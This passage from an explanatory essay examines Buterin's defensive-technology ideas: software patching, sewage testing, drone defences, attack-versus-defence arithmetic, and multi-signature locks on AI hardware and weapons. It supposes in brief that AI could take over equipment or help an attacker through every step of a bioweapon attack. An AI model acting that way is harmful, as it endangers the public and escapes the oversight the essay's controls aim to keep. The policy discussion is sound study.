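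Software repairs help protect the phone itself. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that spyware from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells to governments, had used a flaw in its app to target about 1,400 people, including journalists and human rights activists. WhatsApp fixed the flaw for all its users, which protected them from criminals as well as governments. AI can make such repairs cheaper. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated repair systems. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But attackers can use similar systems, and publishing a fix may show them where to look, as happened with Firefox.

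Protection against infection has little effect on tyranny, though it may deny a ruler an excuse for emergency powers. It can work without much surveillance. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered extra vaccinations to the city's young children. Testing sewage shows which district has a virus but not who carries it. The evidence for cleaning indoor air is weaker. In a trial published in 2025, researchers put germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian nursing homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

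Ukraine listens for incoming drones with a network of about 10,000 microphones, which cost roughly $500 each, and has hung nets over some roads. It uses interceptor drones too, which cost a few thousand dollars and could also hit a person. Citizens could put up nets and microphones against their own government's drones, but a government that controls the streets can remove this equipment.

Some investors and donors now support defensive technology. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, set up a programme called def/acc, according to 80,000 Hours. Balvi, a fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for work on vaccines, air quality and ultraviolet light, and requires its projects to be open source. Buterin acknowledged at the start of 2025 that the leading projects in most of these fields were still proprietary, so a company or government could restrict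 access to them. Researchers have mostly tested whether the tools work, and there is little evidence about whether they make governments easier to hold to account.

### Does the attacker have the easier job?

A defender has to cover every route because an attacker needs only one. Felix made this point about missile shields and shipping containers. If closing each of 20 known routes costs $10 million, the defender has to spend $200 million, and an attacker with $1 million may still find another way in.

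But some defences cover many routes of attack at once. An air filter removes germs that nobody has identified yet, and a software company can send a fix to a billion users for little more than it costs to send it to ten.

A defence can also work even if it lets some attacks through. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters slow the spread enough that the disease dies out even though only about 60 per cent of people take basic precautions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that to 1.5 and precautions cut that by another 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would then shrink to about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infection. With filters alone, the tenth round would bring nearly 58,000.

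Attackers also face obstacles. Someone who has to obtain materials, grow a virus, avoid detection and spread the disease, with an even chance of managing each step, will succeed one time in 16. These obstacles offer less protection if the same AI model can help with every step.

These replies are fairly strong for software and many diseases, but weak for nuclear bombs, which can destroy a city without having to spread. Defenders may also have too little time. Buterin mentions smog and the damaged ozone layer as problems that people have largely solved, but that took decades, and defenders can learn from a first attack only if they survive it.

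### Food, money and prison

Encryption does not stop a ruler from starving people. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government seized grain from Ukrainian peasants and stopped them from leaving to look for food, and millions died. Growing food locally may help people survive a blockade, but it does not stop soldiers from taking the harvest.

Cryptocurrency offers some protection against a government that controls the banks. During the truckers' protests of February 2022, the Canadian government had banks freeze more than 200 accounts without court orders. Supporters sent the protesters bitcoin, but the police told currency exchanges to block a list of addresses, which made it harder to turn the bitcoin into dollars for food and fuel. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the government's use of emergency powers had been unreasonable, which may restrain a later government but came too late to help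 the protesters.

Defensive tools can still help people organise. Suppose encrypted messages raise q, the chance of overthrow, from 0.1 to 0.16 in the earlier model. The ruler would lose 20 by conceding but now expects to lose 21 by repressing, so he concedes. If he can cut q to 0.12 by jailing organisers and shutting off the internet, he expects to lose only 17 by repressing, so he represses. The tools protect people while they prepare a strike or a mass protest, but the ruler concedes because he fears the strike or protest itself. The tools help less once he can run the economy and the army without those people.

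### Who has to agree before anyone uses force?

Defence can't stop everything, so some people will still control very dangerous machines. Requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone uses them could reduce the risk. Buterin proposes such a system for AI.

In 2023 he mainly wanted AI that works as a tool under close human direction, leading eventually to direct links between brains and computers. He doubted that many rival AIs would stay in balance, because keeping power dispersed had taken deliberate effort even within Ethereum. Critics objected that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready.

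Buterin's 2025 essay therefore adds ways to slow AI down. People would be legally liable for harm from AI that they use, provide or build, and perhaps for equipment that they allow an AI to take over. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts the hardware down unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. The signatures would cover every machine or none, which would make it hard to exempt an army. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

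Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the machines. If each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the machines will stop without good reason 27 per cent of the time. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing, all three will do so only 0.1 per cent of the time. With two signatures out of three, both figures would be 2.8 per cent. Under the three-signature rule, a government that controlled one of the bodies could use its veto to blackmail the rest of the world.

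The same rule is safer for launching a weapon, because one refusal prevents an attack. According to Foresight Institute, Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, vetoed his captain's decision to use a nuclear weapon against American ships during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American missile crews also need two officers to launch, which guards against a rogue officer. It doesn't guard against a rogue president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval.

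Requiring a second party's signature offers little protection if that party always agrees. Foresight Institute complains that the court overseeing the National Security Agency approved almost all of the agency's requests. South Korea's parliament was more independent when the president declared martial law in December 2024. That night, 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it, and he backed down within hours. The vote succeeded partly because the soldiers he had sent were reluctant to use force. If he had sent robots, a lock that needed parliament's signature might have restrained them instead, provided he could not order the manufacturer to remove it.
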